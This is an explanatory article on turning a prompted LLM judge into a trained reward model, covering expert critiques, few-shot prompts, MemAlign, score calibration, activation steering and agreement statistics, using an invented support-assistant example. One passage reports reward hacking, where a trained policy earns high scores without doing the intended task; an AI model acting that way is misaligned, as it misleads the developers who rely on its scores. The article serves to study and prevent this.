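# From a prompted judge to a trained reward model: building an AI evaluator from a few expert examples and growing user feedback

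## What are a prompted judge and a reward model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers who build chat assistants, writing aids and coding tools on LLMs need to know whether the outputs are good. People can read a sample, but reading everything is too slow and expensive, so developers use automatic evaluators for much of the work. A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions in its prompt for evaluating an output. A reward model is a model whose weights (the numbers it acquires in training) developers have adjusted so that it scores outputs as people would. Researchers call the system under evaluation the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever decides what to do next.

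### Why a program cannot check some qualities

Some outputs can be checked without a judge. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct answer, or run code against a set of tests, and much recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from training on such checks. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) lists clinical advice, scientific exposition and creative writing among the tasks that cannot be checked this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, says the same of the vast majority of real-world tasks.

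Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a parcel has not arrived. A program can confirm that the assistant's reply quotes the right order number and that the refund it offers matches the shop's records. It cannot confirm that the reply is tactful, or that the customer now knows what to do next. Open-ended tasks like this one rarely have a single correct answer, and the quality of an answer depends on several things at once, such as accuracy, completeness and style (*LLM-as-a-Coach*, 2026). Older automatic metrics measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer, largely by counting shared words. But "we can refund your order" and "we cannot refund your order" share almost all their words and mean opposite things. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions.

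People can often recognise good work without being able to specify it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anyone can see whether the egg came out well, but it is hard to express that as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained with a simple formula will often satisfy the formula without doing what the person wanted.

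People also disagree about what is good. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to compare the outputs of language models. The contractors whose labels were used in training agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed written instructions. The shop therefore has to decide whose judgement of tact its evaluator should reproduce.

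### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of an evaluator is measurement. The shop runs a new version of its assistant on a few hundred old customer messages, has the evaluator score the replies, and compares the average score with the previous version's. The evaluator's random mistakes partly cancel out in the average, but a consistent bias, such as one towards long replies, does not.

Scores can also be used to choose among outputs. In a method called best-of-N, the assistant drafts several replies to the same message, the evaluator scores each one, and the shop sends the highest-scoring draft. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists best-of-N among the methods that leave the policy's weights unchanged. The evaluator has to run while the customer waits, and any mistake it makes can reach the customer.

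The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this loop for language models. Developers collect prompts typical of the task, the policy generates several responses to each, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make whatever appeared in the high-scoring responses more likely, and the loop repeats. When the reward comes from a model of human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

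Training is more demanding of an evaluator than its other uses. It pushes the policy toward higher scores, even where the evaluator is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. Training also requires a lot of scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for about 120 hours with judges that reason before they score, and had to give the judges four machines, as many as the policy used.

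### Three kinds of evaluator

*RightDiff* (2026) sorts evaluators into three families, which differ in what goes in, what comes out and what training has changed.

| | Input | Output | Training for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Instructions, the user's message, one or more outputs | A verdict or score in words, usually with reasons | None |
| Scalar reward model | The user's message and one output | A single number | On human verdicts, usually comparisons |
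| Generative reward model | The user's message, one or more outputs, usually instructions | Written reasoning, then a verdict or score | On human verdicts, or on verdicts from a stronger model |

A prompted judge gets everything specific to the shop from its prompt. Developers can change the standard by editing a paragraph, and the change takes effect on the next reply. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the prompt includes. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a reference solution. Newer models make fewer such errors in arithmetic, but the prompt still has to supply the shop's refund policy.

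A scalar reward model stores its standard for judging responses in its weights. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and training the rest to output a single score. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the model was trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher. Adding five to every score would fit the rankings equally well, so a score of 2.3 means little by itself, and only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is informative. A shop that wanted a pass or fail from such a model would have to set the threshold itself, using labelled examples, and would get no reasons for the result.

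A generative reward model writes out its reasons. NVIDIA's report on its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that started as Qwen3-235B, a large open model that already reasoned in text. It receives the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate responses. It then writes about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and adds a score that ranks them. NVIDIA trained this evaluator by reinforcement learning, then used its scores to train the policy, also by reinforcement learning.

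Evaluators also differ in whether they score one output at a time or compare two. Scoring eight drafts takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. However, *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that many satisfactory responses may all receive the top score, although they differ in ways that matter. Zheng and colleagues add that single scores may become unstable when the judge model changes. Comparisons pick up finer differences, but the order of presentation can sway a prompted judge. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1's in 24%. They addressed this by asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only when both verdicts agreed.

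Comparing outputs is often easier for people than scoring them, as Christiano and colleagues found in some of their tasks. A scalar reward model therefore learns from comparisons, then scores each output on its own.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Lambert heads a section "Generative Reward Modeling (a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge)", Wu counts a general model with a judging prompt as a generative reward model, and Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for both prompted judges and reward models. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, treats prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models as separate categories. The terms overlap because one kind of evaluator can gradually turn into another. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) to reason about two answers and pick the better one. It matched the labels in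 a general preference dataset 67.75% of the time. They then trained the same model on its own reasoning, steering it towards the reasoning that had led to correct picks, and the figure rose to 73.9%. The input and output looked the same before and after; only the weights had changed. Whether the weights have been trained for judging is the most useful distinction, because it determines what the owner has to do when the evaluator is wrong: rewrite a prompt, or collect more data and train again.

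### From human comparisons to language models as judges

Reward models came before prompted judges. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict their answers while the policy trained on its predictions, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3. They first trained it on responses written by contractors, then fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of model outputs, and then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to judge chat assistants, without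 training it for the task, and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They tested it on general chat questions, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would match a particular company's idea of a good reply.

The two approaches have since been combined. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces how developers went from writing prompts for generative evaluators to fine-tuning them on examples, and more recently to training them by reinforcement learning. In 2025 and 2026, developers commonly have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use the grade as the reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes this as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. For tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped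 scalar reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and trained the policy to act as its own generative reward model, which it says needs only a minimal set of human annotations. Other work uses smaller evaluators. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge raised it to 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long.

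### The support assistant

The invented shop starts with much less data than any of these laboratories. Before launch, the head of its support team reads 60 of the assistant's replies and marks each one pass or fail, usually with a sentence explaining why. Each marked reply is an expert example, and the written reason is a critique. Developers use 20 of the examples to write and refine a judge's prompt. They keep the other 40 out of the prompt and any training, and use this held-out set only to test how often the judge agrees with the expert. Sixty labels are far too few to train a reward model as Ouyang and colleagues did.

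*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a real project that began in much the same way. Experts graded a small sample of rewrites produced for a document retrieval system. The researchers distilled those judgements into a rubric that a language model could apply, checked it against held-out expert judgements, and combined its score with an objective measure of retrieval to make a reward. Their training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and gets no training signal when all of them receive the same score. Scores differed in 6.5% of these groups with a right-or-wrong reward, compared with 44.6% with the finer-grained one. The shop's pass and fail marks are similarly coarse, so they are adequate for measurement but would provide little signal for training.

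A year after launch, the shop has thousands of feedback events, which are recorded user actions that may indicate quality, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint, or a human agent's edit to a draft before sending it. These events come from customers and staff rather than the expert, and a customer may click thumbs-down on a tactful reply because it refuses a refund. The steps from the first labels to a reward model in service are as follows.

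1. The expert marks replies and writes critiques.
2. Developers build the prompted judge from 20 of the examples and test it on the other 40.
3. The judge scores replies in the live product while feedback events accumulate.
4. Developers turn the events into training labels, where they can into preference pairs (two replies to the same message, with a label for the better one), and ask the expert to check a sample.
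5. They train a reward model on those labels and compare it with the prompted judge on new expert examples that neither has used.
6. If the reward model does better, it takes over the scoring, then perhaps the choice among drafts, and only after that the training of the assistant.
7. The expert goes on marking a sample of new replies, because the shop's products and rules change, the assistant changes too, and a gap can open between what the reward model rewards and what the shop intends. That gap is called drift, and nobody will find it by looking at the reward model's own scores.

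## How do a few dozen expert examples improve a prompted judge?

Even without seeing the shop's standards, a general language model judges a support reply by whether it answers the question, explains things correctly and is civil. Databricks' *MemAlign*, which presents a tool for adapting judges to expert feedback, points out that such a judge is usually right by general standards. The expert applies narrower standards, which come from company policy and past mistakes. A few dozen expert examples can supply some of this missing information. How much depends on which examples the shop collects and how it uses them.

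### Collecting the examples

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, describes a routine he calls critique shadowing. Like the shop's process, it starts with an expert's pass-or-fail verdicts and critiques. Developers fix any obvious faults these reveal. They then build a judge from the critiques, compare its verdicts with the expert's, and rewrite its prompt until the judge and the expert agree well enough.

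Husain recommends relying on one principal expert, such as the customer service director for a support chatbot. He warns developers against acting as the expert themselves or picking whoever is convenient, because colleagues differ about what is acceptable and the judge then has no consistent standard to match. Relying on one person means the judge learns their quirks along with their knowledge. Husain accepts this drawback, but he advises a company that has to rely on a senior manager's judgement to check it regularly against feedback from real users.

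He is equally firm that judgments should be pass or fail. On a five-point scale, he argues, nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, different raters draw the line in different places, and a team that sees an average of 3.4 does not know what to fix. A forced choice makes the expert decide what matters. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) offers some outside support, citing an earlier finding that ChatGPT gave ratings close to people's on coarse scales such as yes or no but struggled on finer ones.

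Pass or fail is coarse, and finer scales can work if someone defines each point. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues defined what earned a 1, a 2 or a 3 on each of nine qualities, and their judges were close to the experts on four of the nine from the start. Pass or fail is still the sensible choice for a team with 60 labels, because spreading them over five grades leaves very few examples of each.

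The critique records some of the detail that the binary mark leaves out. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a customer's flight as asked without first checking that the customer is sure. The expert passes it because the customer got what they wanted, but notes in the critique that a confirmation step was missing. Husain says a new employee should be able to understand a critique. "Too cold" fails that standard because it doesn't specify which words were cold, what the customer needed, or how a better reply would have gone.

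The critique also has to be based on information the judge will have. Suppose the head of support fails a reply because she looked up the order and saw that the courier had lost the parcel. If the example in the judge's prompt leaves out the order record, her verdict looks arbitrary. Husain lists missing context, terse critiques and overly similar examples as common mistakes in judge prompts.

Husain lists the product's features, the situations it must handle and the kinds of people who use it, then looks for examples that cover the combinations. For example, one customer asks "Where's my order?" with three orders open, and another quotes an order number that does not exist. Before launch, a language model can write these messages, but the replies must come from the real assistant, connected to realistic records. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until he stops finding new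 kinds of failure.

Failures should make up a larger share of the examples than they do of ordinary replies, because judges without expert examples tend to be lenient. When van den Burg and colleagues asked models to grade translations, the models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while human graders used much more of it. Nosov and colleagues also describe their judges as too polite. The judge's mistakes will therefore be mainly on replies that the expert would fail. If 57 of the shop's 60 examples are passes, the other three can do little to correct the leniency, and a judge that passed everything would agree with the expert 95% of the time.

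Borderline cases are also useful because only the expert can say whether, for example, a correct but curt reply to an upset customer is good enough. The judge will probably catch an insulting reply without help. After the first two rounds, Husain searches for more cases like the errors he has already found, while still drawing some at random. Because this set contains a disproportionate number of failures, the shop needs a random sample to estimate how often the assistant fails.

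### When the expert's standard changes

An expert's standard can change while they grade examples. Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where they studied people using EvalGen, an interface they had built. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several possible checks for each, some as Python code and some as prompts for a judge. While it drafts them, it has the user grade a sample of outputs, then keeps the checks that best match those grades. People needed criteria in order to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

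Husain saw the same thing at Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert, read the judge's critiques alongside his own and realised, "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases."

This makes the earliest labels the least reliable. Say the head of support passes several curt but accurate replies among the first 25. The 26th is to a father whose son's birthday present hasn't arrived, and from then on she fails curt replies to upset customers. By her new standard, some of the early passes are wrong. If developers put them in the prompt with the later failures, the judge gets contradictory examples. If they put them in the held-out set, they will count the judge as wrong when it gives the verdict she would now give.

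She should therefore go back over the early replies once she has finished, and again whenever she changes a rule. Keeping the old label and the date helps her trace a later change in the judge's measured agreement to either the judge or the labels. She should also relabel the 40 held-out examples without looking at the judge's verdicts. Reading the judge's critiques made Carter more consistent, which helped Honeycomb's standard, but an expert who reads the judge's reasoning first may also adopt its mistakes, which raises agreement without improving the judge.

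### Putting examples in the prompt

The simplest way to use the examples is to paste some of them into the judge's prompt. Honeycomb's prompt explained the query language, gave guidelines, and then showed worked examples. Each example had the user's request, the assistant's query, Carter's critique and his verdict, in that order. In one, a user asks for the slowest trace, which is the record of a single request through a system. The assistant's query finds the longest duration but does not group results by trace, so the user would see how the maximum changed over time but not which trace was slow. Carter explains this in his critique and marks the query as bad. The judge must also critique the new query before giving a verdict, so that the verdict can draw on the critique.

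Husain sent Carter spreadsheets of the judge's verdicts, Carter added his own, and Husain edited the prompt where the two differed. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time on data where about half the cases were failures. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert and one product. There was also no comparison to show how much of the improvement came from the examples, the guidelines, or Carter's growing consistency.

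Examples helped less in controlled tests. Van den Burg and colleagues added one example for each possible label to the prompts of three models across 29 judging tasks. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B but fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B, and the effect varied widely between tasks. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on a general set of preference judgements, giving each model eight examples. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.6% for one and fell from 57.9% to 50.7% for the other.

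These tests differ from Honeycomb's practice. Van den Burg and colleagues chose examples on which the human raters had agreed, so their prompts left out the borderline cases, where an expert's verdict is most informative. The examples showed only people's labels, and the models were small or are now old. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites more favourable work on essay scoring and instruction following, in which representative examples and added context tended to bring judges' ratings closer to people's, while more complicated rubrics moved them further away. The tests are a good reason not to expect much from a handful of easy cases, but they are weaker evidence about difficult cases with full critiques, which the shop can try on its own held-out set.

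### Turning a critique into a rule

A prompt can hold only so many examples before it becomes long and expensive, and a new customer's problem may not resemble any of them. Developers therefore also turn critiques into general rules, though deciding how general to make them is difficult.

Suppose a customer writes: "The bike was for my son's birthday on Tuesday. It's Thursday and still nothing." The assistant replies: "Your parcel is still at our depot. It will arrive on Friday. You do not need to do anything." The judge passes this because the reply answers the question and the date matches the shop's records. The head of support fails it and writes: "The facts are right but it reads like a tracking page. He missed the birthday because of us. Say sorry for that before giving the date, and tell him what we'll do if Friday slips too." Databricks describes a similar disagreement over a customer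 who was charged twice. The judge approved an accurate explanation, but the expert wanted reassurance first.

The rule "Begin every reply with an apology" fits this critique but is too broad. The judge would fail a good answer to someone who asks whether the shop sells helmets, and it might pass a cold reply that opens with "We apologise for any inconvenience." The rule "If a birthday present is late, apologise for missing the birthday" also fits this critique but is too narrow, because it doesn't cover a bride whose shoes arrive in the wrong size. The head of support probably means something like "When the shop has caused a customer a problem, acknowledge that particular problem before giving the solution. Routine questions need no apology."

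All three rules agree with her verdict on the bike, so developers need other examples to decide between them. If she passed a plain answer about helmets, the first rule is wrong, and if she failed a curt reply about the shoes, the second is incomplete. If the set contains no such cases, developers can find some or show her the proposed rule and ask when it would give the wrong verdict. They should then rerun the judge on the 20 examples they use for building the prompt and read every changed verdict, including the improvements. A new rule can conflict with an old one, such as an instruction to keep replies short.

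A language model can draft these rules, but clarifying a rule does not make it match the expert's judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a procedure that clarified parts of a rubric without using any human labels. Different judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before. For example, a panel of judges could easily apply the rule "Begin every reply with an apology" consistently and still all be wrong about the helmets.

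### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Husain usually edits judge prompts by hand. A prompt optimiser automates this by repeatedly changing the prompt and comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels. DSPy, an open-source library for building language-model programs, includes several optimisers. MIPROv2 generates candidate instructions and sets of examples, then looks for the best-scoring combination. SIMBA concentrates on examples where the program's results vary most between attempts, and has a model write advice based on the differences between good and bad attempts. GEPA has a model read what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. It maintains a varied pool of prompts so that it can keep one that does well on unusual cases.

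These optimisers all need a score to improve, and a score based on few labels is unreliable. If the shop searches with its 20 building examples, each verdict changes the score by five percentage points, so the best of 50 candidate prompts may have won by luck on two or three replies. Databricks recommends collecting a considerable number of labels before using such optimisers, and it attributes some slow early GEPA runs to validation scores that fluctuated on small samples. Husain reports little success with DSPy's optimisers. Neither report is strong evidence against the optimisers, because Databricks sells an alternative and Husain gives no measurements, but small samples also make scores unreliable for anyone who edits prompts by hand. The shop should not use the 40 held-out examples to choose its prompt, whether it uses an optimiser or edits by hand.

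### MemAlign, step by step

MemAlign combines written rules with a store of past cases. Databricks offers it in its commercial platform and in MLflow, an open-source tool for developing machine-learning systems.

An expert first comments on a batch of the judge's verdicts. A language model turns the comments into general guidelines, which the tool stores in what Databricks calls semantic memory. The tool also saves particular examples, especially those the judge got wrong, in an episodic memory. In the shop's case, the rule about acknowledging problems would go into semantic memory, and the message about the bike would go into episodic memory along with the reply and the critique.

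MemAlign builds a new prompt for each reply the judge evaluates. The prompt includes every guideline but only a few stored examples (five in Databricks' tests), which MemAlign finds by searching for texts with similar meanings. For example, a complaint about late wedding shoes would retrieve the case of the late bike. Retrieving only a few examples lets the store grow without making the prompt much longer. The expert can also delete or overwrite old records when her criteria change.

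Databricks tested MemAlign on five kinds of judgement: whether answers were correct, whether they were faithful to a source, whether medical answers were safe, which of two answers people preferred, and how answers scored on ten fine-grained criteria such as humour and cultural awareness. It set aside up to 50 examples from each dataset for adapting the judge and used the rest for testing. It added the examples in batches and measured the judge after each one. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and every experiment was run three times. For comparison, Databricks also adapted judges with MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA on the same data.

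With MemAlign, the judge improved visibly after only 2 to 10 examples, most clearly on answer correctness and the fine-grained criteria. On preferences between two answers, it started below the other methods and caught up after 5 to 10 examples. On new cases, it was better than the optimisers at judging correctness and roughly tied with them on the other four kinds of judgement. Its lead was much larger on examples it had already seen, where it often reached 90% or more while the others levelled off in the 70s and 80s. That is useful for making sure old corrections are still applied, but a buyer should not give it much weight, because MemAlign can look up the same case it is judging.

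With up to 50 examples, adapting a judge through its memory took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.03, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. For most companies, even $5 is little compared with the cost of an expert's time. The speed matters more, because the head of support can correct a verdict and see the effect while she still remembers the case. Searching the memory adds 0.8 to 1 second to every later judgement. This is a nuisance if a customer is waiting for the judge to choose a draft, but harmless when scoring yesterday's conversations.

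Databricks also tested whether experts should spend their time on critiques or labels. It adapted a judge with labels alone, critiques alone, and both, using one criterion, whether a model correctly interprets industry jargon. Critiques had a slight advantage with five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. This supports critiques less strongly than Husain's advice might suggest, but the result comes from a single criterion and may not hold for a quality like tact. Critiques also help in ways the test did not measure, such as reminding an expert why she gave a label three months ago. Training a model's weights on critiques takes many more of them. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues, 2024) started with about 2,000 written by GPT-4.

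### Nine judges for Genie Code

Nosov and colleagues, who also work at Databricks, applied MemAlign to the harder problem of judging whole notebooks of machine-learning code written by Genie Code, the company's assistant for data work. They built nine judges, each for a different quality, such as how the notebook handles missing data or trains its model. Experts graded 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on every quality that applied and gave a short reason for each grade.

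Before any adaptation, the judges' average error (the mean distance between the judge's score and the expert's) was 0.10 or less on four qualities but ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 on another four. An error of 0.68 is very large on a three-point scale. The researchers then divided the notebooks into four groups and scored each group with a judge adapted on the other three, so no judge scored a notebook used to adapt it. Each judge was adapted on at most 37 or 38 examples.

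Three of the nine judges improved significantly, and all three were among the four worst. The other judge in that group, which graded data exploration, got slightly worse, though the change could be due to chance. Human graders also disagreed most about data exploration, and the researchers suggest that this left the tool with no consistent standard to learn from. This supports Husain's preference for using one expert, or at least settling disagreements before giving the judge the labels.

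The researchers had expected the stored cases to do harm, because notebooks are long and varied, and with so few cases to choose from, even the closest match might not be very similar. So they repeated the experiment with only the written guidelines.

| Quality | Error before | Change with guidelines and cases | Change with guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | Fell by 0.500 | Fell by 0.420 |
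| Using the trained model | 0.562 | Fell by 0.438 | Fell by 0.294, not significant |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | Fell by 0.421 | None |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | No significant change | Rose by 0.334 |

The last row is the most instructive for the shop because the judge for logging was already accurate and the guidelines alone made it much worse. A rule drawn from a few critiques can be too broad, like the rule about apologies, and the stored cases seem to have kept the judge from applying such rules where they did not belong. A shop that adds a rule about tact should check that its judge still judges refunds as well as before.

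The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their notebooks at random. By their description, each sample contained 100 notebooks, although they had only 50. That would make the intervals about 30% too narrow, so some barely significant results could lose significance. A bigger concern is that Databricks sells MemAlign and ran both studies. The tests against other optimisers used mostly public datasets, which makes them easier for others to repeat, but the Genie Code notebooks and grades came from Databricks' own product. A replication by a group with no stake in the tool would be much stronger evidence than another positive result from Databricks.

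### Correcting the verdict afterwards

Labelled examples can also help correct the judge's ratings without changing the prompt. If the judge's "excellent" usually means the expert's "good", a statistical mapping fitted to those examples can adjust for its generosity. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) notes that this avoids the retraining a fine-tuned judge needs whenever the rubric, the subject or the underlying model changes.

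van den Burg and colleagues tested a very simple mapping on their 29 tasks, usually fitting it on 100 labelled examples and testing it on 300. They describe it as a regression from the judge's labels to human labels. Because the judge gives exactly one label each time, the solution reduces to counting:

w(a, b) = n(a, b) / (n(a) + λ)

Here n(a) is the number of examples to which the judge gave label a, n(a, b) is the number of those to which a person gave label b, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mapping is a lookup table that replaces each judge label with the human label that has the largest weight. For example, it replaces "non-serious" with the label people most often gave to the examples the judge labeled "non-serious".

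On one medical task, a nurse had marked many replies "not medical" where the models tended to answer "non-serious". Translating one label into the other raised Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy from 5.6% to 79.9%, and one or two examples of each label gave most of that gain.

The paper reports an average improvement of 142% across tasks and models, which makes the method sound better than it is. Most of that average comes from two tasks on which the models started at around 5% accuracy. For Claude-3 Sonnet, the mean improvement was 117%, but the median was only about 7%. On one of those two tasks, rating the fluency of summaries, three quite different models all ended within about half a percentage point of 80%. We would expect this if the mapping had learned to give nearly every summary the most common human rating, which raises accuracy without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

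Such a table is almost useless for the shop's pass-or-fail judge. With two labels, it can only keep the verdicts, swap them, pass everything or fail everything. It can't fail the cold reply about the bike while passing a warm one, because the judge gave both the same label. Consistent with this, the mapping left accuracy unchanged for all three models on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

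A mapping can do more when its input is more than a single score. In *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each output on several dimensions in a single call, including helpfulness, accuracy, coherence and tone, and a small statistical model is trained to predict the human verdict from all the scores together. If the shop's judge gave separate marks for accuracy and for acknowledging the customer's problem, this model could learn that, for the head of support, a high mark for accuracy does not make up for a low mark for acknowledgement. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's written reasons as well as its score, which also recovers information that the score alone leaves out.

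On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat answers, SAJA raised accuracy from 78% to 86%. On summaries, it raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking from 0.60 to 0.74. Correcting a single overall score left the correlation at 0.60, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the items on it. The small model also gives some idea of which verdicts to trust. Kola and colleagues could automate 44% of the MT-Bench judgements with 99.6% accuracy by accepting only the model's most confident verdicts and leaving the rest to people.

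SAJA needs more labels than the shop has at launch, though. Kola and colleagues say it usually needs 100 to 500. On MT-Bench, SAJA did no better than guessing by one of their measures even with a fifth of the available labels (400 or more), although on summaries a fifth worked nearly as well as the full set. SAJA also scored 5.71% higher than a judge whose prompt GEPA had optimised on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran that test on about 1,000 internal examples and withheld the details as confidential.

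*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaled the scores of two fine-tuned judges using different numbers of human-rated items, and found that simple rescaling was unreliable with very few. With fewer than about 40 items, the range of plausible correlations with human scores included zero. For one judge, the rescaled scores never did as well as the original ones, even with more items. Giving the judges human-rated examples to read while scoring worked better than rescaling for both. This supports the idea behind MemAlign, that a judge gains more from seeing relevant cases than from having its scores adjusted afterwards, although the paper did not test MemAlign itself.

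### Steering the model from inside

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* uses the examples to change the model's internal state as it judges. A language model has many attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers run each labelled example through the model and record the activity of these heads at the end of the text. They average the recordings, then search for the heads that matter most for the judgement, using the labelled examples to check each choice. To score a new output, they insert the averaged activity at those heads and ask the model whether the output meets the criterion. The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes".

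Steering changes no weights and adds nothing to the prompt. On the general preference test mentioned earlier, the better of the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 76.1% when steered with 12 examples and 77.2% with 130. With eight examples in its prompt instead, it scored 74.6%. Training some of its weights on the same 130 examples gave 73.6%. So most of the benefit came from the first dozen examples, and for this model steering worked better than prompting with examples or training weights.

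The gains were much larger when the examples illustrated one well-defined fault. In one test, each pair contained a correct answer and a wrong one lengthened with padding. Without examples, the same model preferred the correct answer only 1.4% of the time. Eight examples in the prompt raised this to 8.7%, and steering with 80 examples raised it to 78.4%. The researchers think steering suits narrow criteria best, because a few examples can define a fault like padding but can't represent everything that makes an answer to a mathematics question good. Tact is probably broader than the first criterion and narrower than the second. To test steering on tact, the shop would have to run an open model itself, because companies that rent out models over the internet don't let customers alter a model's internal activity.

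## What can a few dozen labels prove about a judge?

After writing the judge's prompt from 20 of the shop's examples, the developers run the judge on the 40 replies they held back. The head of support passed 30 of these and failed 10. The judge agrees with her on 29 of the passes and 7 of the failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Expert fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
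| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

### Agreement and chance

The two agree on 36 of 40 replies, or 90%. Another 40 replies would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the shop needs a confidence interval, a range of true agreement rates that fit the result. For a single pass rate on fewer than 100 examples, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval after comparing many methods in simulations. With p for the observed share, n for the number of examples and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

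(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 36 out of 40, the Wilson interval is about 77% to 96%. The better-known formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. The judge agreed with 29 of the expert's 30 passes, for which this formula gives an upper limit of 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%.

The Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* suggests redrawing the labelled set at random ten times (bootstrapping) and checking that the scores stay high. Arawjo found that most bootstrapped confidence intervals are too narrow with fewer than 100 examples. Redrawing also can't add a kind of failure that is missing from the 40 replies.

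A judge that passed everything would agree with the expert on 30 of the 40 replies, or 75%, which is only just below the bottom of the interval. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. The expert passes 75% of the replies and the judge 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% and both fail 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, and so agree on 65%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 35 points that the judge achieves:

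(0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.71

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.61, the conventional threshold for "substantial agreement". The shop's judge appears to exceed it, but a rough 95% interval for its kappa runs from 0.45 to 0.98.

### The ten failures

Agreement and kappa each combine two abilities of the judge, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of replies the expert passed that the judge also passed, here 29 out of 30 or 97%. Specificity is the share of replies she failed that the judge also failed, here 7 out of 10 or 70%. (Chrome for Developers treats a failure as the thing to detect, so the 70% would be "recall" in its guide.) The shop built the judge mainly to catch bad replies, but specificity is the less certain of the two figures. It is based on only ten replies, so each one moves it by ten points, and its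 Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

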